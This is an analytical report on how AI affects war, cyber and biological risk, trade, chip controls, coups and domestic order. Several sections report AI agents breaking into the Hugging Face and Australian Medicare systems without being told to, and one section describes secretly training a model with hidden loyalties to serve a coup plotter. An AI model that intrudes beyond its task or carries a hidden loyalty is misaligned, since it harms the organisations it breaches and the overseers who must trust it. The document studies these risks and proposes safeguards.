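AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that the best open-weight models of mid-2026 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. A joint British and American test in July, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found the Chinese model Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models. On The Last Ones, a multi-step attack test, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the American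 models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 still completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027.

The delay gives defenders a head start if they get the closed models first. Suppose defenders use a new model to find 90 of 100 flaws, while attackers still have an older one that finds 50. The attackers can exploit five flaws if the defenders repaired everything they found, and 50 if they repaired nothing. A four-month head start is therefore plenty for a company that repairs flaws within hours, as Haigh recommends, but helps little if a company takes a year.

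Defenders don't always get that head start, because attackers can misuse closed models too. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude model for 80 to 90 per cent of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. Some experts quoted in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* doubted that the campaign was so automated. The attackers broke into only a minority of the targets. Anthropic detected and stopped the campaign, which it could not have done if the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines.

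There is a fairly good case for long-run optimism about software security, because defenders own the code, can search it for flaws before they release it and can send one repair to millions of machines. The next several years could still be bad, especially for organisations that can't replace their old systems.

### Why biology may favour the attacker for longer

In biology, defenders can't distribute a fix to everyone at once. China published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and scientists designed a vaccine within days, but Britain did not authorise one until December. Most of that time went on testing and manufacturing, so AI that designed a vaccine in an hour would have saved only days. Meanwhile, if cases of a disease double every five days, ten cases become about ten million in 100 days.

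*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. In that case, having a better model would not be enough to protect people. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biology and that AI could increase it. Defences that need no new design, such as clean indoor air and protective masks, could help because they work against many diseases at once.

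An attacker has physical work to do as well. In the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to make biological weapons failed. AI could supply knowledge that such a group lacks, but handling cells and equipment takes practice.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 that tested how much AI helps with this. Researchers assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The participants then attempted laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus. About 5 per cent of the group with AI completed the core series of tasks, which was the trial's main measure, compared with about 7 per cent of the group without it. This difference could easily be due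 to chance.

This trial is better evidence than a written test, on which a model can do well without helping anyone in a laboratory. Its result also seems to conflict with the British government's claim two months earlier, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, that AI was helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. But only about nine people in the trial completed the series, too few to rule out a substantial effect, and the group with AI did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The models are also now more than a year old, and the trial doesn't show how much current ones would help a novice or a trained biologist.

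### A world in which a few people could destroy it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been good or mixed, but the urn could also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. To show how a technology could make mass destruction easy, he asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common materials. This turned out to be physically impossible, but nobody knew that beforehand.

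Bostrom argues that our present way of running the world could not survive a black ball of this kind. Governments can't reliably stop individuals from secretly doing something very destructive, and they struggle to solve problems that need every country to cooperate. People also have many different motives, so in a large enough group somebody will want to cause destruction. If one person in a million would use such a weapon and 1,000 people could make it, the chance of an attack is about 0.1 per cent. If ten million people could make it, we should expect ten attackers.

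To bring the expected number of successful attacks down from ten to 0.01, a civilisation would have to stop 99.9 per cent of them. Bostrom thinks this might require extremely effective policing, perhaps including constant surveillance of everyone by cameras and microphones, with AI analysing the recordings. It might also require a form of global government that no country could opt out of. He says a black ball could make these measures necessary, but accepts that they might still be wrong all things considered.

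The main objection is that whoever controlled the surveillance could use it to crush all opposition. The resulting tyranny might last indefinitely, and could be as bad as the disaster the surveillance was meant to prevent. The surveillance would certainly harm innocent people too. If the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of those ten million people, the police would have about 10,000 false suspects for ten real attackers.

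The objection seems strong while nobody knows whether a black ball exists, because the surveillance would be dangerous from the day it started. But it doesn't refute Bostrom's claim that a world with a black ball would be in terrible danger. Narrower controls would carry less risk of tyranny. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check what their customers request, which requires watching one kind of transaction instead of everybody's lives.

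### Mistaking an AI agent for a foreign state

Bostrom's argument concerns people who want to do harm, but in several cases in 2026 AI agents broke into computer systems without being told to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July reached its live systems, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days after it ended. OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

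Another case took far longer to come to light. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI had documented the breach internally by 12 August and told the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after it happened. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office did not hear of the breach for nine days.

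The agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no sign that it had seen patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" (Information Age, *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*). The government was more worried that its own systems had not detected the breach. An OpenAI executive later agreed that it might never have been discovered without the company's email (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

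Australia set up a taskforce, opened a forensic investigation and began considering whether to make companies report such incidents. The Associated Press reported in September that OpenAI's agents had also probed American government websites over the summer. That month the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Australia knew who was responsible for the Medicare breach because OpenAI admitted it, and Australia and the United States are close allies. If an American company's agent instead entered a Chinese ministry's network during a dispute over Taiwan, Chinese investigators might trace the activity to American computers and see a capable intruder going through official files. The American government could honestly say it knew nothing, since the company might not have noticed yet. But it would say the same if it were guilty, so China would have little reason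 to believe the denial.

As with a missile warning, the same evidence would look more alarming in a crisis. If China thinks American spies and stray agents each have a 2 per cent chance of breaking into the ministry in a quiet month, it should consider them equally likely to be behind an intrusion. If a crisis raises only its estimate for spies, to 20 per cent, the probability it assigns to spies being responsible should rise to about 91 per cent.

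AI also weakens the clues that investigators use to identify attackers. In December, American officials concluded that hackers linked to China had probably used Artex to break into systems connected to the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture. They based this on when the hackers were active and which networks they chose, according to LB.ua's *NYT* (2026). But an AI agent can work at any hour, and it may choose a target only because it is looking for the answer to a question. Artex is also available to anyone, so its use is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. China denied responsibility, and an FBI alert about the tool in November had not linked it to the breaches or blamed China for them.

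Governments have tolerated a lot of hacking without going to war, which is the best reason not to expect a stray AI agent to start one. Asked about the suspected Chinese attacks, President Trump said, "We spy on China, they spy on us." That tolerance might not extend to an agent that damaged a power grid, or that was found in a nuclear command network during a crisis. A government would then have hours or days to decide how to respond, which may not be long enough to find out who was responsible. OpenAI needed a week to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

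States may also exploit the confusion. A government that wanted to sabotage a rival could use an AI agent and, if caught, blame a company's experiment. Each real accident makes that excuse more believable and deliberate attacks harder to deter.

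## Economic growth, trade and the chip supply

Governments avoid attacking each other partly because they benefit economically from peace. AI could make that benefit much larger if the world economy grew so much that even a modest share of it was worth more than all of today's. But AI also depends on chips made in a few factories in Taiwan, and a country's access to those chips depends on whether other governments let it buy or rent them.

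### Sharing a much larger economy

Drexler (2024), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that the prospect of enormous growth gives rivals a reason to cooperate. When resources are fixed, one side gains only what the other loses. If AI multiplied resources a thousandfold, two equal states could each become 1,000 times richer by keeping their present shares. A state that took 90 per cent of the total would become 1,800 times richer, and Drexler thinks the difference would hardly be worth fighting for. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also see shared abundance as a reason to cooperate.

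The argument can be tested with a smaller, tenfold increase. Suppose two states each start with an economy of 1. If they share the growth, each ends up with 10. If one tries to seize everything, it gets 20 if it wins and 0.1 if it loses. If every doubling of wealth is worth the same to that state, sharing is worth about 3.3 doublings and victory about 4.3, while defeat loses it 3.3. The state should gamble only if its chance of winning is above 87 per cent. Without growth, it would be choosing between keeping 1 and gambling on 2 or 0.1, and a 77 per cent chance would be enough.

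Growth makes the state more cautious here only because it would also lose the growth if it were defeated. If a defeated state still had 1, a tenth of what it would have had by sharing, the threshold would be 77 per cent again. So the argument works best if a war would wreck the economy that produces the abundance. If war destroyed only a fixed amount, the losses from fighting would be smaller relative to a bigger prize, as in Fearon's model.

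Drexler accepts that counting doublings doesn't fully capture his point, since taking the other half always adds one more doubling. He relies instead on how people see large gains in advance. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care far more about getting $200,000 instead than about getting $200 million rather than $100 million. That seems right about personal spending, but a government may not feel the same way about the size of its army.

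### What growth can't enlarge

Military security depends on what the other side has. If two rivals both become ten times richer and keep spending a twentieth of their income on weapons, neither is safer. Drexler thinks defences could keep a poorer state safe from a richer one, but he leaves the details for later work. He also admits that the desire for power over other people remains a problem however rich everyone becomes.

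Some goods also stay scarce. Tyssedal argues in *The Mirage of Abundance* that AI cannot end scarcity. *AI and the Economy* (2026) expects AI to make knowledge and design much cheaper but notes that land, energy, physical resources and human time will remain limited. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), people whose needs are met will compete for status, so they will pay more for things valued for their scarcity.

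Cheaper production can make scarce things more expensive. Suppose people spend 80 per cent of their income on things AI can produce and 20 per cent on land, which is in fixed supply. If AI halves the cost of the things it can produce and people buy no more of them, 40 per cent of their income is left over. If they spend all of that on land, its price triples. But if they buy twice as many AI-produced goods, nothing is left over and the price of land stays the same. *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a fuller model, in which the owners of scarce assets gain only if automation frees more resources than extra demand uses up.

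States have often fought over particular places, and economic growth can't create more land in Jerusalem or another Taiwan. A very rich China might care less about the losses it would suffer in taking Taiwan, or it might care more about protecting its prosperity. We can't tell from Drexler's argument which of these would happen.

Growth may also be uneven. In a toy example by MacAskill and Moorhouse, two economies follow the same accelerating path, but one is a little further along it. The leading economy is about 20 times the size of the other after one period and about 150 times after two. Both states become much richer, but the one behind loses nearly all its relative power, which gives it the motive for preventive war that Powell describes.

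Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility, but notes that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so the other countries together would outgrow it if they traded freely and had the same technology. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc would therefore need more than half of world output and would have to stop others from copying its technology.

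The United States would find it difficult to gain economic dominance through AI, because American AI companies would earn a great deal by selling their services to factories abroad, and the new technology would spread with the sales. Forethought thinks the likeliest route to such dominance is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips. Trade spreads the gains that Drexler hopes will keep the peace, so a government that wants to keep its lead has a reason to restrict trade.

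### When trade restrains war

Liberal theorists of international relations argue that trade prevents war because fighting would interrupt it. Realists reply that a country that depends on foreign supplies is vulnerable and may use force to secure them. Both views have much evidence behind them, according to *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict*, a review essay by the political scientist Jack Snyder. Britain and Germany, for example, went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners.

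Copeland, in *Economic Interdependence and War*, tries to settle the dispute by looking at what leaders expect. Leaders want peace if they think trade will continue, because trade will make their country stronger, but if they think a rival will cut off that trade, their dependence on it becomes a reason to fight. Modern Diplomacy's *International Conflicts from the View of Trade Expectations Theory* (2020) explains that leaders who foresee a severe decline may come to see war as the lesser of two evils.

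Suppose trade is worth 10 to a state. Being cut off would leave it at −5, worse off than if it had never traded, because it would have to rebuild industries it had given up. A war to seize what it needs is worth −2. If the state sees an 80 per cent chance that trade will continue, peace is worth 7 on average. If it sees only a 10 per cent chance, peace is worth −3.5 and war looks better. Its current trade is the same in both cases. If it could replace its imports easily, so that being cut off left it at 0, it would keep the peace even with a 10 per cent chance of continued trade.

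Japan in 1941 is the usual example of pessimism about trade leading to war. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which cut off supplies that summer. In December, Japan attacked the American fleet and the countries that lay between it and the oil of the Dutch East Indies. However, the United States had cut off the oil because Japan was already conquering its neighbours. A government that plans a war also expects to lose its trade, so pessimism about trade may be a result of aggression as well as a cause.

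This makes the theory hard to test. Copeland uses case studies from the Napoleonic Wars to the Cold War. One reviewer in an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable has doubts about his research design, though the reviewer shares his interest in economic causes. The theory is most convincing as a warning that heavy trade doesn't guarantee peace.

### Whether chips protect Taiwan

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia designs many of them in California, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them, mostly in Taiwan, using machines from the Dutch company ASML. An American industry report put Taiwan's share of the world's capacity for the most advanced logic chips at 92 per cent in 2019. TSMC has since started producing advanced chips in Arizona too, but Taiwan remains by far the most important place to make them.

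Some people think the concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan protects the island, and call it a "silicon shield". A war would probably stop production, which would harm China's economy along with everyone else's. The concentration also gives the United States a strong reason to defend Taiwan. Even if China captured the factories intact, it would gain little, because they need foreign machines, spare parts, chemicals and engineers to keep running.

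The opposite argument is that China might want to stop Taiwan's chip production even if it couldn't take over the factories. Suppose Taiwan's advanced chips are worth 10 to China and 40 to the United States. Both countries would lose a lot if the factories were destroyed, but the United States would lose more. If American export controls reduce the chips' value to China to 2, China would lose much less from an attack, while the United States would still lose 40. The controls would then have weakened the protection that the factories give Taiwan.

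Chips alone are unlikely to decide whether China invades Taiwan. China claimed the island long before it made chips, and an invasion would risk nuclear war and the loss of most of China's foreign trade. But chips could affect the timing. A Chinese government that believed American AI would soon make an invasion impossible might see a blockade as a way to slow American progress in AI. Moving chip production elsewhere would reduce what China could gain from a blockade, but it would also weaken one of America's reasons to defend Taiwan.

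### Cutting China off from chips

The American government has limited sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but it has often changed how strictly. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal for certain chip licences with case-by-case review. The rule caps shipments of each product to China at half the quantity sold for use in the United States. Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations* reports that officials approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026.

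Chinese companies could also use chips they weren't allowed to buy by renting them, mostly in South-East Asia. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to close this gap with a rule requiring exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the limit as the equivalent of about 750 H100 chips, roughly a thousandth of the computing power of the largest site Epoch AI had recorded by May. The rule also applies to companies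 from 21 other countries, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The rule covers chips already abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to get a licence, while others need permission before they start. Most chip shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is an American company that meets the reporting requirements. Computing used only for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, can be exempt.

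China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. China dominates the supply of several minerals that American industry needs, including gallium and germanium for electronics and antimony for ammunition. It had banned exports of all three to the United States, then suspended the ban until late November, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. China could also restore its controls on rare earths, which are used in magnets for motors and missiles, but this would probably end the trade truce the two countries agreed in October 2025 and later extended to 10 January 2027.

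Each country can badly hurt the other by stopping exports, which may be why both have kept returning to the truce. At their meeting in Shenzhen three days after the rule came out, Xi said the two countries should keep disagreements from escalating. But this kind of economic deterrence tends to weaken with use. Every new threat gives American companies a reason to open mines and refineries outside China, and Chinese companies a reason to make their own chips. If both succeed, each country will be less vulnerable but also have less to lose from a war.

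### Whether a lead in chips keeps the peace

The case for controls is that they could keep China too far behind to try for dominance in AI. The United States could then afford to slow down for safety, as Aschenbrenner hoped, and China's armed forces would have less powerful AI to use in a war. Critics of the decision to sell China Nvidia's H200 chips argued that the sales would help its military and erode the American lead. Controls also act slowly, and a country that falls behind over ten years has more time to adapt than one that suddenly faces a decisive new weapon.

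Copeland's theory suggests the opposite danger. If China's leaders believe AI will decide which countries are powerful, and that the United States will never let them buy or rent enough compute, they have a reason to act while they are still strong. The controls also seem to confirm AI's importance, since the United States has little reason to withhold something it thinks unimportant. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports Nvidia's argument that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, although Nvidia had sales to protect.

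So far the controls have led to efforts to get round them. Chinese AI companies rushed to reserve computing capacity overseas in the weeks before the November rule, as The Tech Portal notes, and China has supported its own chipmakers for years. A state that can stockpile, smuggle or build substitutes has much better options than war. Japan in 1941 had a limited stock of oil and no substitute for it. Chips also keep working after new supplies stop, whereas oil can be burned only once. China is therefore less desperate than Japan was, though it might become more desperate if its own chips stopped improving while American AI advanced quickly.

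Selling chips to China after a fixed delay might preserve much of the US lead while still giving China something to expect from trade. Trump has suggested selling it Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the best chips doubled in performance every two years and China could always buy two-year-old ones, it would stay one doubling behind. It could still fall far behind in AI if capability jumps when compute passes some threshold.

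China would also have to believe that the sales would take place. American policy on chips has changed direction repeatedly since 2022, and Congress is considering a bill that would also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. A president who leaves office in January 2029 can't guarantee which sales his successor will allow. China has the same difficulty reassuring American companies about minerals, because it can suspend a ban and then bring it back.

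## Order within states

Whether a government keeps its predecessor's promises depends partly on how it came to power and whom it has to please. AI could affect both. People who lose their jobs to AI may turn against their government, and a government with enough AI may need their support less. But AI could also make a country rich enough to look after everyone, or help citizens who disagree find terms they can accept.

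### Fewer first jobs

Some of the most detailed evidence on AI and jobs comes from American payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied firms that together employed between 3.5 and 5 million people, and ranked occupations by how much of the work a language model could do. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the most exposed two fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with the others. In data ending a year earlier, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

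Firms reduced young people's employment mainly by hiring fewer of them, not by dismissing more. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The falls are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

Total employment at the same firms grew by about 6 per cent over the period, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by about 4 per cent. This is consistent with research that finds no general loss of jobs, and the dispute is mostly about young workers. Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. They admit that the gap shrinks when they account for education and that it is smaller in national surveys. They also admit that some of it began before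 ChatGPT, and they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young people in the United States and Britain. A Brookings review describes research on AI and the labour market as still at a very early stage. There is fairly good evidence that starting a career has become harder in some occupations, but mass unemployment caused by AI remains a forecast.

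### Whether lost jobs lead to unrest

People have sometimes fought machines that took their work. Weinberg, in *Will the AI backlash spill into the streets?*, recalls the Luddites, English textile workers who rioted in the early 1800s after new machines eliminated skilled jobs. They killed a factory owner, and the government sent roughly 12,000 troops to restore order. Many Americans also feared automation in the early 1960s, when unemployment was high, but no comparable wave of violence followed.

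More recently, unemployed young people have joined large protests. EPI's *The link between joblessness and social unrest* cites Spain in 2011, where youth unemployment was 46 per cent. One country in one year is weak evidence, however, and other research contradicts the simple idea that unemployed people rebel. In the 1930s Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only factory had closed. The villagers became apathetic, and many gave up on politics. *Do Working Men Rebel?* (Berman, Callen and colleagues, 2011) compared districts in Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines and found no sign that higher unemployment led to more attacks on the government and its allies.

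Unrest also needs a trigger, which may have little to do with jobs. GlobalCapital's *Street fury a portent of global unrest if economies cannot generate jobs* cites Nepal, where protests escalated after a state ban on social media and brought down the prime minister, and Indonesia, where politicians had awarded themselves new perks during a cost of living crisis. In Madagascar, anger over power and water shortages led to a coup.

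A government's response to hardship may matter more for public order than the hardship itself. In *Austerity and Anarchy*, Ponticelli and Voth found that cuts in public spending tended to precede riots and demonstrations in Europe between 1919 and 2008. If AI destroys jobs but raises output, a government could afford to spend more. Suppose a country produces 100, of which workers earn 60, and AI raises output to 120 but lowers wages to 54. Owners of capital would then receive 66 instead of 40, so a transfer of 6 would leave workers no worse off and owners 20 better off. Higher output doesn't guarantee that transfer, so workers would have to get it through politics.

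### How a few people could seize power

A coup usually needs the help of many people who could refuse. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to take power in Moscow, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that AI could remove this protection by doing the work of the soldiers, officials and engineers a plotter needs.

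If a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of refusing in a way that ruins it, the plot succeeds less than 1 per cent of the time. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time. In reality these decisions are not independent, because people watch what others do. A coup that looks certain to succeed can win over soldiers who would have resisted a doubtful one.

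Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways for a small group to get this kind of help. A head of state could insist that military and government AI obey him personally, and use it to ignore courts and elections. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train a model to serve him while it appeared to behave normally. If governments used that model widely, or it helped to build later models, the hidden loyalty could spread. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves and have it plan the coup, design weapons or break into military networks.

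The proposed safeguards are meant to restore the check on coups that came from needing the cooperation of people whom AI could replace. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks, and outside auditors would check the models for hidden loyalties. Several independent groups would have access to the most capable models. Governments would require military AI to follow the law and would buy it from more than one company, so that a single corrupted model could not control the whole force.

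If AI could be trained to refuse to take part in a coup, a force that used it might resist one better than human soldiers do. Plotters can bribe soldiers or threaten their families, but every copy of a well-trained model would refuse. However, the copies would fail together, so one successful change to the model could turn all of them to the plotters' side. It would also be hard to decide whom the AI should obey in a constitutional crisis. If two people each claimed to have won an election, the AI would decide the outcome by obeying either one, but if it refused both, the army could not defend the country.

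For now, plotters would still need people to arm and repair drones, and to keep the power stations running after they seized a capital. The argument is therefore mostly about a future with much more automation. But armies are already buying automated systems, and it would be easier to write these rules into the contracts now than to add them later.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

Governments already use AI to control their citizens. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matched 9,267 reports of protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020 with police purchases of facial-recognition AI. When unrest in a prefecture (an area smaller than a province) rose by one standard deviation, police purchases there rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Police forces that bought the technology later hired fewer officers, and a larger share of their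 new hires worked at desks.

It is harder to find out whether the technology works, because police buy it where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. To avoid this problem, Beraja and colleagues used local weather, which affects whether people take to the streets when there is unrest elsewhere in China. In prefectures with one standard deviation more police AI, weather that favours unrest had about a quarter less effect. Where police had more of both AI and high-resolution cameras, it had about half as much effect. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, made no detectable difference, which suggests that differences in wealth or quality of government do not explain the result.

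The estimates are fairly imprecise, and they describe protests that depend on the weather, which may be the easiest to discourage. They also concern facial recognition from before 2021. A current model could read messages and summarise what it learned about each person, work that used to require an analyst.

Repression also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a police contract that followed local unrest, a firm had produced about 49 per cent more software, including products for ordinary businesses, and it became about three times as likely to start exporting. Other governments can then buy software that Chinese police paid to develop.

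### Persuasion by chatbot

A government or party that can change people's minds has less need to arrest them. Researchers from AISI, Oxford and two other universities tested how well AI can change minds in four experiments with 6,923 people (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

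AI moved opinions by about 14 points compared with the control group. Ordinary people moved them by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. They did not improve significantly even after coaching that let them practise against the AI.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up.

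AI also persuaded people to act. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI increased the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity.

Most of this had worn off by September 2026, when the researchers asked participants again, five to ten months after they had discussed policies. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid, whereas most voters would not spend 15 minutes arguing with a campaign's chatbot. But hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots every week, and repeated small effects might add up.

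If rival parties have equally good AI, much of their persuasion may cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying it would then gain power, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists compete with richer opponents. Earlier studies found that chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy theories as well as into them, so AI persuasion doesn't always harm public order.

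### Quiet streets and hidden anger

A fall in protests can mean that people are more content or that they are more afraid. By 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 90,000 people in a country of about 16 million, and the streets had been mostly quiet for decades. That October about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, and the security forces held back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

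This kind of repression hides grievances from everyone, including the government. Suppose surveillance halves the yearly chance of an uprising, but anger builds up for so long that each uprising kills three times as many people. The country would look calmer in most years, but the expected number of deaths would be 50 per cent higher.

AI might help a dictatorship suppress unrest for much longer than East Germany did. It could identify organisers before a march began, and automated police would not hold back as the forces in Leipzig did. A dictatorship that nobody could overthrow would leave its victims without any peaceful way to change how they live, and might kill or imprison more of them than a civil war would, even though some people would call it stable.

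### If the state no longer needs its citizens

A government might gradually stop serving its people even if nobody seizes it by force. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states look after citizens partly because they need them. Citizens pay taxes, fight in wars and staff offices and police stations. States that wanted productive workers and motivated soldiers had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators also need people to carry out their orders.

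Suppose educating a child costs the state 10 and raises the taxes that child will later pay by 15. A government that cares only about revenue will pay for the education. If AI does most skilled work, education might raise those taxes by only 5, and the same government will stop paying. A democratic government might continue because voters want it to, but education would then depend on elections rather than on the government's financial interest.

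Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to get weaker. Companies that profit from AI could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Competition between countries would push governments to hand decisions over to AI, since those that kept people in charge might fall behind. Laws that AI helps to write and interpret could become too complicated for citizens to use. All of this could happen without anyone planning it, even if every AI system obeyed its owner.

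The main comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But Norway has enormous oil revenue and remains a democracy. It already had strong democratic institutions when it found the oil, which suggests that countries should strengthen theirs before AI replaces much human work. Pensioners are another exception. Most of them don't work, yet governments spend heavily on them. They vote in large numbers, and workers expect to be pensioners one day.

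Critics also doubt that the process would go undisturbed. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of this kind assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people gradually lose power. A slow loss of power would give voters time to notice and governments time to tax AI profits or reserve certain jobs for humans. Kulveit and colleagues answer that the people best placed to resist would be losing wealth and influence at the same time. That makes early action important but doesn't show that the loss is inevitable. Voters still have a great deal of power, and the payroll evidence suggests that most still have jobs.

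### Better services and an AI mediator

Kulveit and colleagues accept that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. These changes would remove some common reasons for revolt. A tax office that answers within a minute and takes no bribes may do more for a government's legitimacy than a new police force. Faster growth could also help, because gains are easier to share than losses.

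AI may also help people who disagree find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Help Humans Find Common Ground in Democratic Deliberation*, tested the Habermas Machine, a system named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Small groups of British participants wrote their opinions on questions such as immigration and the minimum wage. A language model drafted statements that the whole group might accept, and a second model predicted how each person would rank them. The group then criticised the winning draft, and the system revised it.

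Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms as well as the majority's views. But the preference was slight, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The participants also had nothing at stake. Two factions in a civil war might fully agree on a statement and still fight because neither trusts the other to disarm.

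An AI mediator could talk to millions of people at low cost and without tiring, which could make citizens' assemblies possible on a scale that nobody could staff today. Whoever ran it could slightly tilt the statements it drafts towards their own views. Participants in the persuasion experiments could rarely tell when an AI was misleading them, so outsiders would need to check a public mediator's work.

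### How trouble at home can lead to war

A leader who may lose office can gain from a war that harms the country. Argentina's military government faced an economic crisis and, on 30 March 1982, a large union protest in Buenos Aires. Three days later it invaded the Falkland Islands, and cheering crowds filled the square where the protest had taken place. The protest did not cause the invasion, which the government had already planned. Scholars disagree about how often leaders start wars to distract their citizens. Riots can also discourage a war, because the government may need its army at home.

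*Fighting at Home, Fighting Abroad* (Gleditsch, Salehyan and Schultz, 2008) found that a state with a civil war is considerably more likely to get into armed disputes with other states. Most of these disputes arise from the civil war itself, for example when a neighbour supports the rebels or an army chases them across a border. If AI caused serious violence inside a large country, foreign governments would have reasons to intervene, especially if they were worried about the security of its nuclear weapons or its most capable AI.

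Concentrated power can make a state more likely to start a war. Weeks (2012), in *Strongmen and Straw Men*, compared authoritarian governments and found that those whose leaders answer to a strong group of civilian officials start conflicts about as rarely as democracies do. Personal dictators and military rulers start more, because they have less to fear from colleagues if a war goes badly and tend to hear only what they want to hear. A ruler who replaced his generals and ministers with AI would have even fewer people able to stop him. But a ruler who felt completely safe at home would not need a war to stay in power.

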